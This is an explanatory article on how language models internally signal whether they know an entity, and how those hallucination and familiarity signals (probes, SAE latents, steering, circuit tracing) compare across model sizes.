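# How knowledge awareness and hallucination signals inside language models change with model size

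## What internal signals of knowledge does a language model carry, and how are they read?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. When asked about a person or place it has learned little about, it often hallucinates, producing fluent text that is false or made up. The network's internal state tends to differ in these cases, and researchers can read several of the differences. Some show up as soon as a name appears, others just before the answer or after a sentence is complete. Model size is measured in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and a signal found in a model with two billion parameters may look different in one with seventy billion.

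### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. Such a model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. The vector that a transformer keeps for each token and updates layer by layer is the residual stream. Layers only ever add to it, so Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, can write the state after layer $\ell$ as the starting vector plus every update so far:

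$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}\sum_{c}\Delta h_c^{(\ell')}$$

Here $c$ indexes the components of a layer. These components can pass results across layers and tokens only through the residual stream, so it is the natural place to look for signals.

The components are attention heads and MLPs, also called feed-forward networks. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each position, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones and brings in a weighted mix of their contents, so the state at a token depends only on the text up to that point. The MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of values, called neurons, applies a simple non-linear function and compresses the result back to the original width. Activations are all the values the network computes on a given input, whereas parameters stay fixed once training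 ends. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Directions and linear probes

In the smallest model of Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 family, a state consists of 2,304 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions. A property lies along a direction in this space if states further along that direction have the property more strongly. A famous example is the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) recounts that this direction responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When researchers forced its value to ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself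 as the bridge. This is an example of steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Steering tests whether a direction affects the output or is only correlated with it.

Not every property is represented as a single direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues consider a claim about a direction well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The choice of feature can matter a lot. In a model of the board game Othello, linear classifiers were 62–75% accurate at recovering whether a stone was black or white, but 99% accurate at recovering whether it was "mine" or "yours".

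The usual way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that takes activations as its input. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, put trivia questions to models, stored the residual stream at the last token of each question, let the model answer and marked the answer right or wrong. They then averaged the states in each group and took the difference:

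$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The two averages are $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$, and $\mu$ is their midpoint. The score is how far a new state $h$ lies from $\mu$ along $w$. For example, if the averages are (4, 3) and (1, −1), $w$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 1). A new state at (2, 2) scores 0.5, slightly on the "right answer" side.

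The common alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts $w$ step by step until the probe's outputs fit the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prefer the difference of means. If another property overlaps with the property of interest, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel the overlap, and that direction may no longer match the one along which the model represents the property of interest. In their interventions, the difference of means also influenced the model's output more.

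Researchers mostly grade probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three famous athletes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invented ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The famous athlete scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can reach 1 even if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its scores don't match how often cases are actually positive.

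A probe must be tested on examples it was not trained on. In a space of 1,536 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 84 states perfectly, however they are labeled, so success on the training examples proves nothing. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 questions for choosing the layer, split the rest into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Picking the best of many layers can also inflate a result. To measure this effect, Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of the Polish model family Bielik, shuffled the labels at random and repeated the whole search over layers. Although the shuffled labels left no real signal to find, with 84 prompts the best layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.72 to 0.74 in one in twenty shuffles.

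Applying a probe to statements unlike its training data is a harder test. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and applied them to negated sentences. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes from layers 4 to 10 did almost perfectly on the plain statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones, meaning they scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The signal they detect in those layers evidently tracks truth only in sentences without "not".

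### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property for which someone has supplied labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. The motive for building one is that single neurons are hard to interpret. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains, a neuron often responds in unrelated contexts, possibly because the model packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. An SAE rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, use this form:

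$$a(x) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = a(x)W_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $a(x)$ is much longer than $x$, but JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold $\theta$ to zero, and few values survive. Each entry is a latent. When a latent is active, the decoder adds its direction (one row of $W_{\text{dec}}$) in proportion to its activation value, and the sum $\hat{x}$ should come close to $x$. Training minimises

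$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a(x) \rVert_0,$$

the reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for every active latent. What a latent stands for is a matter of inspecting the texts that activate it.

An inactive latent is weak evidence that the information it tracks is absent. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that a dictionary can split one property over several latents, or let a specialised latent absorb part of a broader property. A latent may then stay at zero even when the information is present. They also warn that a latent can predict a behaviour well without being part of the computation that produces it, and the same is true of probes.

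### Four signals and one question

Take the question "When was the player LeBron James born?" and the same question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

The earliest signal is entity familiarity, which marks whether the model has learned about the entity. Ferrando and colleagues read it at the last token of the name. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They found latents that are active almost exclusively on one group or the other. One latent for unknown entities responds to Wilson Brown and to the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The name comes before the word "born" in the prompt, so the signal at that token concerns the player far more than the birth year. Brzezinka prefers to read familiarity at the end of the prompt, because a rare string of letters can disturb the activations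 at the name itself, regardless of what the model has learned.

The advance correctness signal consists of activations at the last token of the question that predict, before the model produces any answer token, whether the answer will be right. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues detect this signal with a probe. A high probe score for the LeBron James question means that the model's activations resemble those that preceded correct answers to other questions.

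Output probabilities provide a measure of confidence without access to the model's layers. For LeBron James, a model might put 90% of the probability on one year, and for Wilson Brown spread it over thirty. One summary that takes little compute is the entropy of the first answer token, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one token dominates. Token entropy reflects variation in wording as well as uncertainty about the fact, since "10 cents" and "$0.10", an example from Liang and colleagues, are the same answer in different tokens. Semantic entropy addresses this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning, which takes several times as much compute. On the Bielik models, first-token entropy separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of roughly 0.68 to 0.83, while Brzezinka's linear probes reached 0.99 to 1.00.

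The remaining signal comes from a finished statement, such as "LeBron James was born in 1984." Researchers feed the statement to the model and read the model's internal state at the end of the sentence. Marks and Tegmark read it at the closing punctuation mark, where the models they studied gather information about the whole sentence. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built an early classifier of this type, a small neural network. They trained it on statements about five topics and tested it on another, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes. Because the statement need not come from the model, Poulis and colleagues distinguish the truth of an input sentence from the correctness of the model's own output. A model's internal state may well indicate that a given birth year is right even if the model fails to produce that year when asked.

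The four signals are separate from the decision to answer. Abstention, which means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, is a behaviour, and it can change even when the question doesn't. For example, a Gemma 2 model declined to answer the question about Wilson Brown, but invented an answer when Ferrando and colleagues steered it with the latent for known entities.

### When the signals come apart

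Suppose the model wrongly replies that LeBron James was born in 1986. Entity familiarity is high, and correctly so, because the model has learned a great deal about him. The advance correctness signal should be low, but it is high for some errors of this kind. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that one of Mistral 7B Instruct's highest-scoring wrong answers gave the writer A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

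Brzezinka measured the gap with 42 famous and 42 invented Polish athletes. In the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99, yet the model described none of the famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The models with 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters described 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 correctly every time. Under this strict grading, some answers failed only because a length limit had cut them short. Even a more lenient rule gave only 6 for the smallest model, and 33 for the largest. Small models mostly identified the athlete correctly but added false honours, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

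Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, and much less whether the result is true. For example, "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. A model can use that link to answer "Chicago" both for "Barack Obama studied in the city of", which is correct, and for "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which is wrong. To sort errors, they blocked attention from the subject's tokens and measured how far the output probabilities shifted. They classed an error as driven by associations with the subject if its shift was larger than the average for correct answers. For a Llama model, detectors distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors.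 Some of this overlap comes from the sorting rule itself, which selects errors that resemble correct recall, but interventions on parts of the computation that the rule does not use supported the same conclusion.

Familiarity signals can also be wrong in the other direction, marking unknown names as known. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that the commercial models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names. These figures describe the models' output, which may not match their internal activations.

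### What changes when a model gets larger

A larger model usually has more layers and a wider residual stream, and it stores more facts. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) gives the details for one family of models. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions.

| | 2B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 | 46 |
| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 | 4,608 |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 |
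| TriviaQA score | 60.4 | 76.6 | 83.7 |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 2 | 8 | 13 |
| Distilled from a larger model | yes | yes | no |

The last two rows show that the models differ in more than size. The 27B model saw more than six times as much text as the 2B model. The two smaller models learned by distillation, in which a model copies the probabilities of a larger one, while the largest learned from the text directly. If a signal is sharper at 27B, results from this family alone cannot show whether the parameters, the data or the training method is the cause. Training data is also uneven in the successor family, for which *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion tokens for the 1B model and 14 trillion for the 27B. The Bielik models differ in other ways. The 4.5B model has 60 layers and the 11B model only 50, developers made the 7B model by pruning and distilling a larger one,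 and the two larger models split names into tokens differently from the two smaller. *Pythia* (2023) describes a more uniform suite, whose models share one architecture and are trained on their data in a consistent order at every size.

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, is another confound. To reduce hallucinations, the Gemma Team included examples that encourage hedging and refusals, so how often a Gemma 2 model abstains depends on this training as well as on its size.

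The tools used to measure these signals change with model size. A wider residual stream gives a probe more inputs, and each model needs its own SAEs, so results for two model sizes can differ because their SAE dictionaries differ. Under a labelling rule like that of Ferrando and colleagues, the list of known entities also depends on the model. If a 9B model answers more questions correctly than a 2B model, some athletes labelled "unknown" for the 2B model will be labelled "known" for the 9B model.

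## How does a model register that it knows an entity?

Ferrando and colleagues give the fullest account of entity familiarity. They looked for SAE latents that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, then changed those latents to see whether the model's answers changed. They did most of this on Gemma 2 2B and repeated much of it on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

### Sorting entities into known and unknown

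The names come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and cover 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. The model had to complete several facts about each entity, in prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". Players have three attributes (birthplace, birth date and teams), and films have six, including director, genre and release date.

Ferrando and colleagues dropped every entity for which the model got exactly one attribute right, since their labelling rule counts such entities as neither known nor unknown. This removes the most doubtful cases, but some labels are still wrong. A model can guess a film's genre without having learned anything about the film, or know a lot about a player and still miss the three facts on the list. They accepted this noise because they only needed two groups that differ clearly overall. They used half of the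 entities to find latents, 10% for validation and 40% for testing.

### Finding the latents

At the last token of each name, they recorded which latents were active in each layer. For latent $j$ in layer $\ell$, let $f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$ be the share of known entities on which it is active, and $f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j}$ the share of unknown ones. The separation score for unknown entities is the difference:

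$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{\ell,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{\ell,j}$$

A latent that is active on 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones has a score of 0.6 for unknown entities, which is the difference between the two rates. Its score for known entities is the reverse difference, -0.6.

A latent could score well on players because of some quirk of players' names. To find latents that work for every kind of entity, Ferrando and colleagues computed the score separately for each entity type $t$, and ranked each latent by its worst result:

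$$\text{unknown entity latent} = \arg\max_{\ell,j}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{unknown},t}_{\ell,j}$$

Suppose one latent scores 0.9 on players, films and songs but 0.1 on cities, and another scores 0.5 on all four. The second ranks higher, even though its average is lower. Latents active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection were also excluded, because they respond to much more than names.

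In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off. The worst-type score follows the same pattern, so the latents that work across all four types are concentrated in the middle layers. The top-scoring latent for known entities is in layer 13 and the one for unknown entities is in layer 15, both on the plateau. A later audit, *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), measured how well these two latents classify 800 held-out entities. The AUROC was 0.874 for the known latent and 0.745 for the unknown latent, so a single latent is a useful detector but far from perfect.

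Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity latent on 6%.

Another worry is that the latents respond to predictable text. Famous names are often easy to predict (for example, "Men" is a likely word after "12 Angry"), so a latent for predictable tokens could look like a latent for known entities. Ferrando and colleagues compared the latents' activations on ordinary web text with the probability that Gemma 2 2B had given each token. The correlation was 0.067 for the known latent and zero for the unknown one, and they called both negligible. But the low correlation for the known latent is weaker evidence against this worry than it seems, because that latent is active on only 0.6% of tokens. If it were simply on or off, and the tokens that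 activate it were one standard deviation more predictable than the rest, the correlation would still be only about 0.08.

### Changing the answer

Google DeepMind trained the SAEs on the base model, but Ferrando and colleagues tested abstention in the chat model, which has learned to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities and counted stock phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information". They steered the model by adding a latent's direction, multiplied by a strength, to the residual-stream vector at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The strength was 400 to 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector.

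Adding the unknown latent made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question in all four categories, including one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known latent reduced abstention only slightly, although the model's invented answer about Wilson Brown shows that this latent can cause a hallucination.

They also removed the unknown direction from the model's weights. Every matrix that writes to the residual stream lost its component along $d$, here a row vector of length 1:

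$$W^{\text{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

For example, if $d$ is (1, 0), a row (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). After this change, no component can write along $d$ at any layer or token. The chat model then declined far fewer questions, which suggests that abstention normally depends on this direction to some extent. Since the SAEs learned the direction from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues infer that post-training reused a mechanism the base model already had.

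The latents also affected the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know the player…?", Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" even for unknown names. Adding the unknown latent to prompts about known entities weakened its preference for "Yes", and adding the known latent to prompts about unknown entities strengthened it a little.

### How far the steering results go

Very strong steering can have erratic effects. When asked where the player Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model invented an answer, Berlin. Adding the unknown latent at strengths of 200 to 400 made it decline to answer. At 500 it described him as a professional soccer player, and at 1,200 its reply began with a fragment of a word.

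Che and Li repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions at a strength of 400, and abstention rose from 33% to 79%. They classified the replies with a language model and checked its labels against human ones. The original experiment's search for stock phrases would have counted 92% of the same steered replies as abstentions, so part of the near-total effect came from how replies were scored.

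Che and Li also found that the steering pushed the unknown latent far outside its normal range. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent's value before thresholding had a median of about 5 and never exceeded 32, but the published steering raises it to about 118. They set the latent to chosen values at only the last token of the name. Setting it to 15.5, a high but natural value, changed abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, which is within the margin of error. Setting it to 118 raised abstention to 49.0%.

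Another test used pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. The model declined to answer the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown latent's value from the unknown question into its known partner reproduced 12% of that difference, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. Doing the same with the known latent reproduced 5% and removed 20%. None of the four effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

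The state at the name's last token carries information that affects the answer. Che and Li asked questions such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?", then repeated them with a rarer name for the same entity, in this case "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole residual-stream vector from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the known latent's value lowered it by 0.2 points. The latent indicates that the model recognises the name, but most of the information that helps it answer is elsewhere in the vector.

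This does not overturn the result from removing the unknown direction from the weights. Che and Li's edits affected one token in one layer, while the change to the weights affects every token and layer. That difference can matter a lot. Removing another direction, which governs whether the model follows an instruction to refuse, lowered refusals by 6 points when done at a single token and by 45 points when done everywhere.

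Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap with a different latent in the same chat model. The latent was active on 88% of invented entities and on no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change how often the model declined to answer. Familiarity can still strongly affect how often a model declines when researchers use a direction fitted to the whole activation. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that such a direction moved Gemma-4-12B from declining every question to declining none.

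### From the name to the facts

Recognising a name does not produce a birth year. Ferrando and colleagues therefore examined how the model retrieves facts, using activation patching. They ran the model on a known entity, stored part of its internal state and inserted it into a run on an unknown entity. They then measured how far the output moved towards the known entity's answer. If the known player's team is the Lakers and the unknown player's prediction is the Warriors, the measure is

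$$\frac{\text{logit}(\text{Lakers}) - \text{logit}(\text{Warriors}) \ \text{after patching}}{\text{logit}(\text{Lakers}) - \text{logit}(\text{Warriors}) \ \text{in the known run}}$$

A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities. A result of 1 means the inserted state fully restored the known run's preference.

In both Gemma 2 models, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads then move facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the answer. In Gemma 2 2B, two of these later heads, one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, matter for all four entity types. They promote words such as "Raptors" and "NBA" for the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, and "Jamaican" and "reggae" for the song "Boombastic".

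Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. An attention weight depends on how well the query computed at the current position matches the key computed at the earlier token. A familiarity signal at the name's last token could therefore change the key and raise or lower these heads' attention to the name.

Steering experiments support this explanation. Adding the unknown latent at the name reduced attention to the name, even for known entities, and adding the known latent increased attention to unknown names. When Ferrando and colleagues measured this effect across many heads, they used a strength of 100, much lower than in the abstention tests. By Che and Li's calibration, that would raise the unknown latent by about 28, which is large but close to its natural range. The attention result is therefore less likely to be an artifact of extreme values. It does not show how much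 of the model's ordinary abstention results from reduced attention to the name.

### A latent for uncertainty

Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for latents that predict wrong answers, using only questions that a chat model had answered rather than declined. They read the activations at a chat-format token after the question, so this is an example of the advance correctness signal.

They compared each latent's average activation before correct and incorrect answers:

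$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{correct}}/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}/n_{\text{error}}}}$$

The denominator accounts for how much activations vary within each group and how many examples there are. As before, they favoured latents that worked for every entity type.

The best latent predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It comes from layer 13 of 18 in Gemma 2B, a model from the generation before Gemma 2. Ferrando and colleagues used this older model because Gemma Scope, their source of SAEs, has none for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The test excludes players because the model declined almost all questions about them. In ordinary text, the latent is active on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation". It may therefore represent the general idea of being unknown, which the model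 also uses when it doesn't know an answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Ferrando and colleagues found latents with a similar separation between right and wrong answers.

### Three models are not a scaling curve

In all three models, the most general latents were in the middle layers, adding the unknown latent increased abstention, and removing its direction from the weights reduced abstention. The effects on abstention were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, adding the known latent did not reduce abstention.

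The table gives the other results for the three models. For the attention tests, Ferrando and colleagues compared each model's top latent with ten random latents and counted how often the top latent's effect was significantly stronger in the expected direction.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs that activate the known latent | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
| New songs that activate the unknown latent | 53% | 55% | 76% |
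| Web-text tokens that activate the known latent | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Web-text tokens that activate the unknown latent | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.6% |
| Known latent raises attention to the name | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unknown latent lowers attention to the name | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

It is too early to conclude that familiarity latents have less influence in larger models. As the last row shows, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are almost the same size, yet their results are at opposite extremes. The second-best unknown latent in Gemma 2 9B also beat the random latents in 9 of 10 tests. Choosing another latent within one model changed the result as much as moving from 2 billion parameters to 9 billion.

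The SAEs differ too, and those for Gemma and Llama come from different projects. Che and Li note that retraining an SAE can produce different latents even for the same model. If an SAE splits the signal for unfamiliarity across several latents, its top latent will be weaker, even if the model's internal signal is just as strong.

The models also declined questions at different rates before steering. Llama already declined most questions about unknown entities, which left little room for an increase, so Ferrando and colleagues also tested it on known entities. In the attention tests, they used a steering strength of 20 for Llama and 100 for the Gemma models, whose activations are on a different scale.

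In one comparison, Che and Li fitted a direction to the average difference between known and unknown entities instead of using SAEs, and still found opposite patterns in the two model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value along this direction from an unknown entity into the question about a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in abstention, but the reverse edit removed only 7%. In Gemma 2 2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. Size is only one of several differences between these two models.

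Further replications show that the signal is widespread, but not how it changes with model size. For instance, Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* found a latent with an AUROC of 0.814 in Qwen3.6-27B, which adds a fourth kind of model and another SAE. A useful scaling comparison would need several sizes from one family, the same entities, and a measurement that does not depend on one latent per model.

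### Default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Gemma experiments do not show how familiarity leads a chat model to answer or decline. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that has 30 million features. Like SAE latents, few of these features are active at once. For a given prompt, they could then trace which features strengthened or suppressed others as the model computed the first word of its answer.

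The model doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. Outside the chat format, it continued a sentence about him with "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant which sport he plays, it apologised and said that it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

Lindsey and colleagues found that features for the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, reinforce this. When the model is asked which sport an unfamiliar person plays, sports-related features push it to name a sport, but the push to decline is stronger.

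When the prompt is about Michael Jordan, features related to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified".

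Some tests did not fit this account. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they captured only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. The method also holds the original attention patterns fixed, so it cannot show whether recognising a name changes attention in Claude as it does in Gemma.

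The circuit suggests how a hallucination can arise without outside interference. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the error as a misfire in which the model recognises a name, the known-entity features suppress the default refusal, and the model produces a plausible answer even though it lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and the model declined to answer when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough. It had also declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, for whom none of the known-answer features were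 active.

If larger models use a similar circuit, better recognition of names may not reduce hallucinations. A larger model would recognise more people and so decline fewer questions, but it would not have learned the answers to some of the questions it newly attempts. These hallucinations would become rarer only if the model's knowledge of such facts grew as fast as its recognition of names.

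## Do known and unknown entities separate better in larger models?

A larger model recognises more names, but its internal state may not separate known names from unknown ones any more sharply. Few researchers have measured this separation at several model sizes. Even small models score almost perfectly on easy tests, which leaves little room for larger models to improve. Results on harder tests are mixed, and training data seems to matter more than parameter count.

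### Measuring separation

Suppose a probe gives every entity a familiarity score. How well the scores separate known from unknown entities depends on the distance between the two group averages and on how much the scores vary within each group. The measure $d'$ ("d-prime") divides the distance by the spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{known}} - \mu_{\text{unknown}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group, assumed to be the same for both. If known entities average 10, unknown ones average 4 and $\sigma$ is 3, then $d'$ is 2. The groups separate better if their averages move apart or if the scores within each group become more alike.

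If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, $d'$ also determines the AUROC. Pick one known and one unknown entity at random. The difference between their scores averages $d'\sigma$, and because both scores vary, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

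$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The table shows the results for three values of $d'$. The last column assumes 42 entities in each group, which makes 1,764 pairs.

| $d'$ | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.839 | 284 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 4 |

An increase in separation from 3 to 4 raises the AUROC by only 0.015, while an increase from 1.4 to 2.4 would raise it by 0.116. With groups this small, chance can easily hide a gain of 0.015, since a single known entity that scores below all the unknown ones lowers the AUROC by 0.024. Once every known entity outscores every unknown one, the AUROC is 1 and stays there even if the groups move further apart.

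### Which entities count as known

Researchers who compare model sizes can label entities as known or unknown based on fame, and use the same list for every model. This keeps the test constant, but the labels may be wrong for a small model. If it has learned about only half of the "famous" athletes, the other half will score low and reduce $d'$. A larger model that has learned about all of them will have a higher $d'$, even if its signal for any familiar name is no stronger.

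The alternative is to label entities separately for each model, based on which questions it can answer, as Ferrando and colleagues did for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. These labels fit each model, but the groups change with size. Imagine 10 famous entities, 30 moderately famous ones and 60 obscure ones, with familiarity scores of 10, 5 and 0 in both a small and a large model. The small model can answer questions only about the famous entities, so its known group averages 10 and its unknown group 1.7. The large model can also answer questions about the moderately famous ones, so its known group averages 6.25 and its unknown group 0. The gap shrinks from 8.3 to 6.25, and $d'$ falls from 5.0 to 4.1 (taking $\sigma^2$ as the average of the two groups' variances), even though every entity has the same score in both models.

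The unknown group can also become harder to separate. A larger model may partly recognize many people's names from training without having learned any of the tested facts about them. Partial knowledge is common even in small models. Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts and failed to recall others for 1,865 of the 3,669 entities examined in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025). Dropping doubtful cases helps within one model, but it removes different entities at each model size.

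### Four Bielik models and one list

Brzezinka compared the four Bielik models on a fixed list of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has 42 famous names, such as the composer Fryderyk Chopin, 42 real but obscure ones, such as small villages and lower-league athletes, and 42 invented ones that look like ordinary Polish names. That makes 504 prompts per model, each asking for one sentence on who a person is or what a place is. Brzezinka trained a probe on each layer's state at the end of the prompt. The table gives the best layer's AUROC for separating famous from invented names.

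| | 1.5B | 4.5B | 7B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Cities | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Writers | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.999 |
| Musicians | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

The smallest model is already at the ceiling. Its 95% confidence interval for athletes runs from 0.974 to 1.000, which, by the formula above, is consistent with any $d'$ above about 2.7. The 11B model could have twice the separation of the 1.5B model without this test detecting it. Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences of less than about 0.05 in samples of this size, and no two models in the table differ by that much.

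Picking the best layer inflates these figures only slightly. When Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the athletes and measured the AUROC on the other half, the averages were 0.977, 0.993, 0.977 and 0.991, which again did not rise steadily with model size.

Invented names might be easy to detect only because they are unusual strings of letters. Comparing famous athletes with obscure ones avoids this problem because all the names are real. The probes separated these groups just as well, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000, so familiarity explains most of the separation. But this comparison is also too easy to reveal an effect of model size.

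### Measures with room to improve

Brzezinka also tried a measure that needs no trained probe. The hypothesis was that recalling a familiar entity activates a compact set of neurons, while an unfamiliar one leaves activity more spread out. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in a layer's MLP, its share of the activity and the concentration of the whole layer are

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{concentration} = \sum_i p_i^2$$

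The concentration is 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity, and 0.25 if four neurons have equal shares. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the shares and reported whichever measure worked better. The AUROCs for separating famous from invented athletes were 0.946, 0.984, 0.957 and 0.972, from the smallest model to the largest. These also show no trend. Entropy was the better measure in the three smaller models, but concentration was better in the 11B model, where entropy reached only 0.896.

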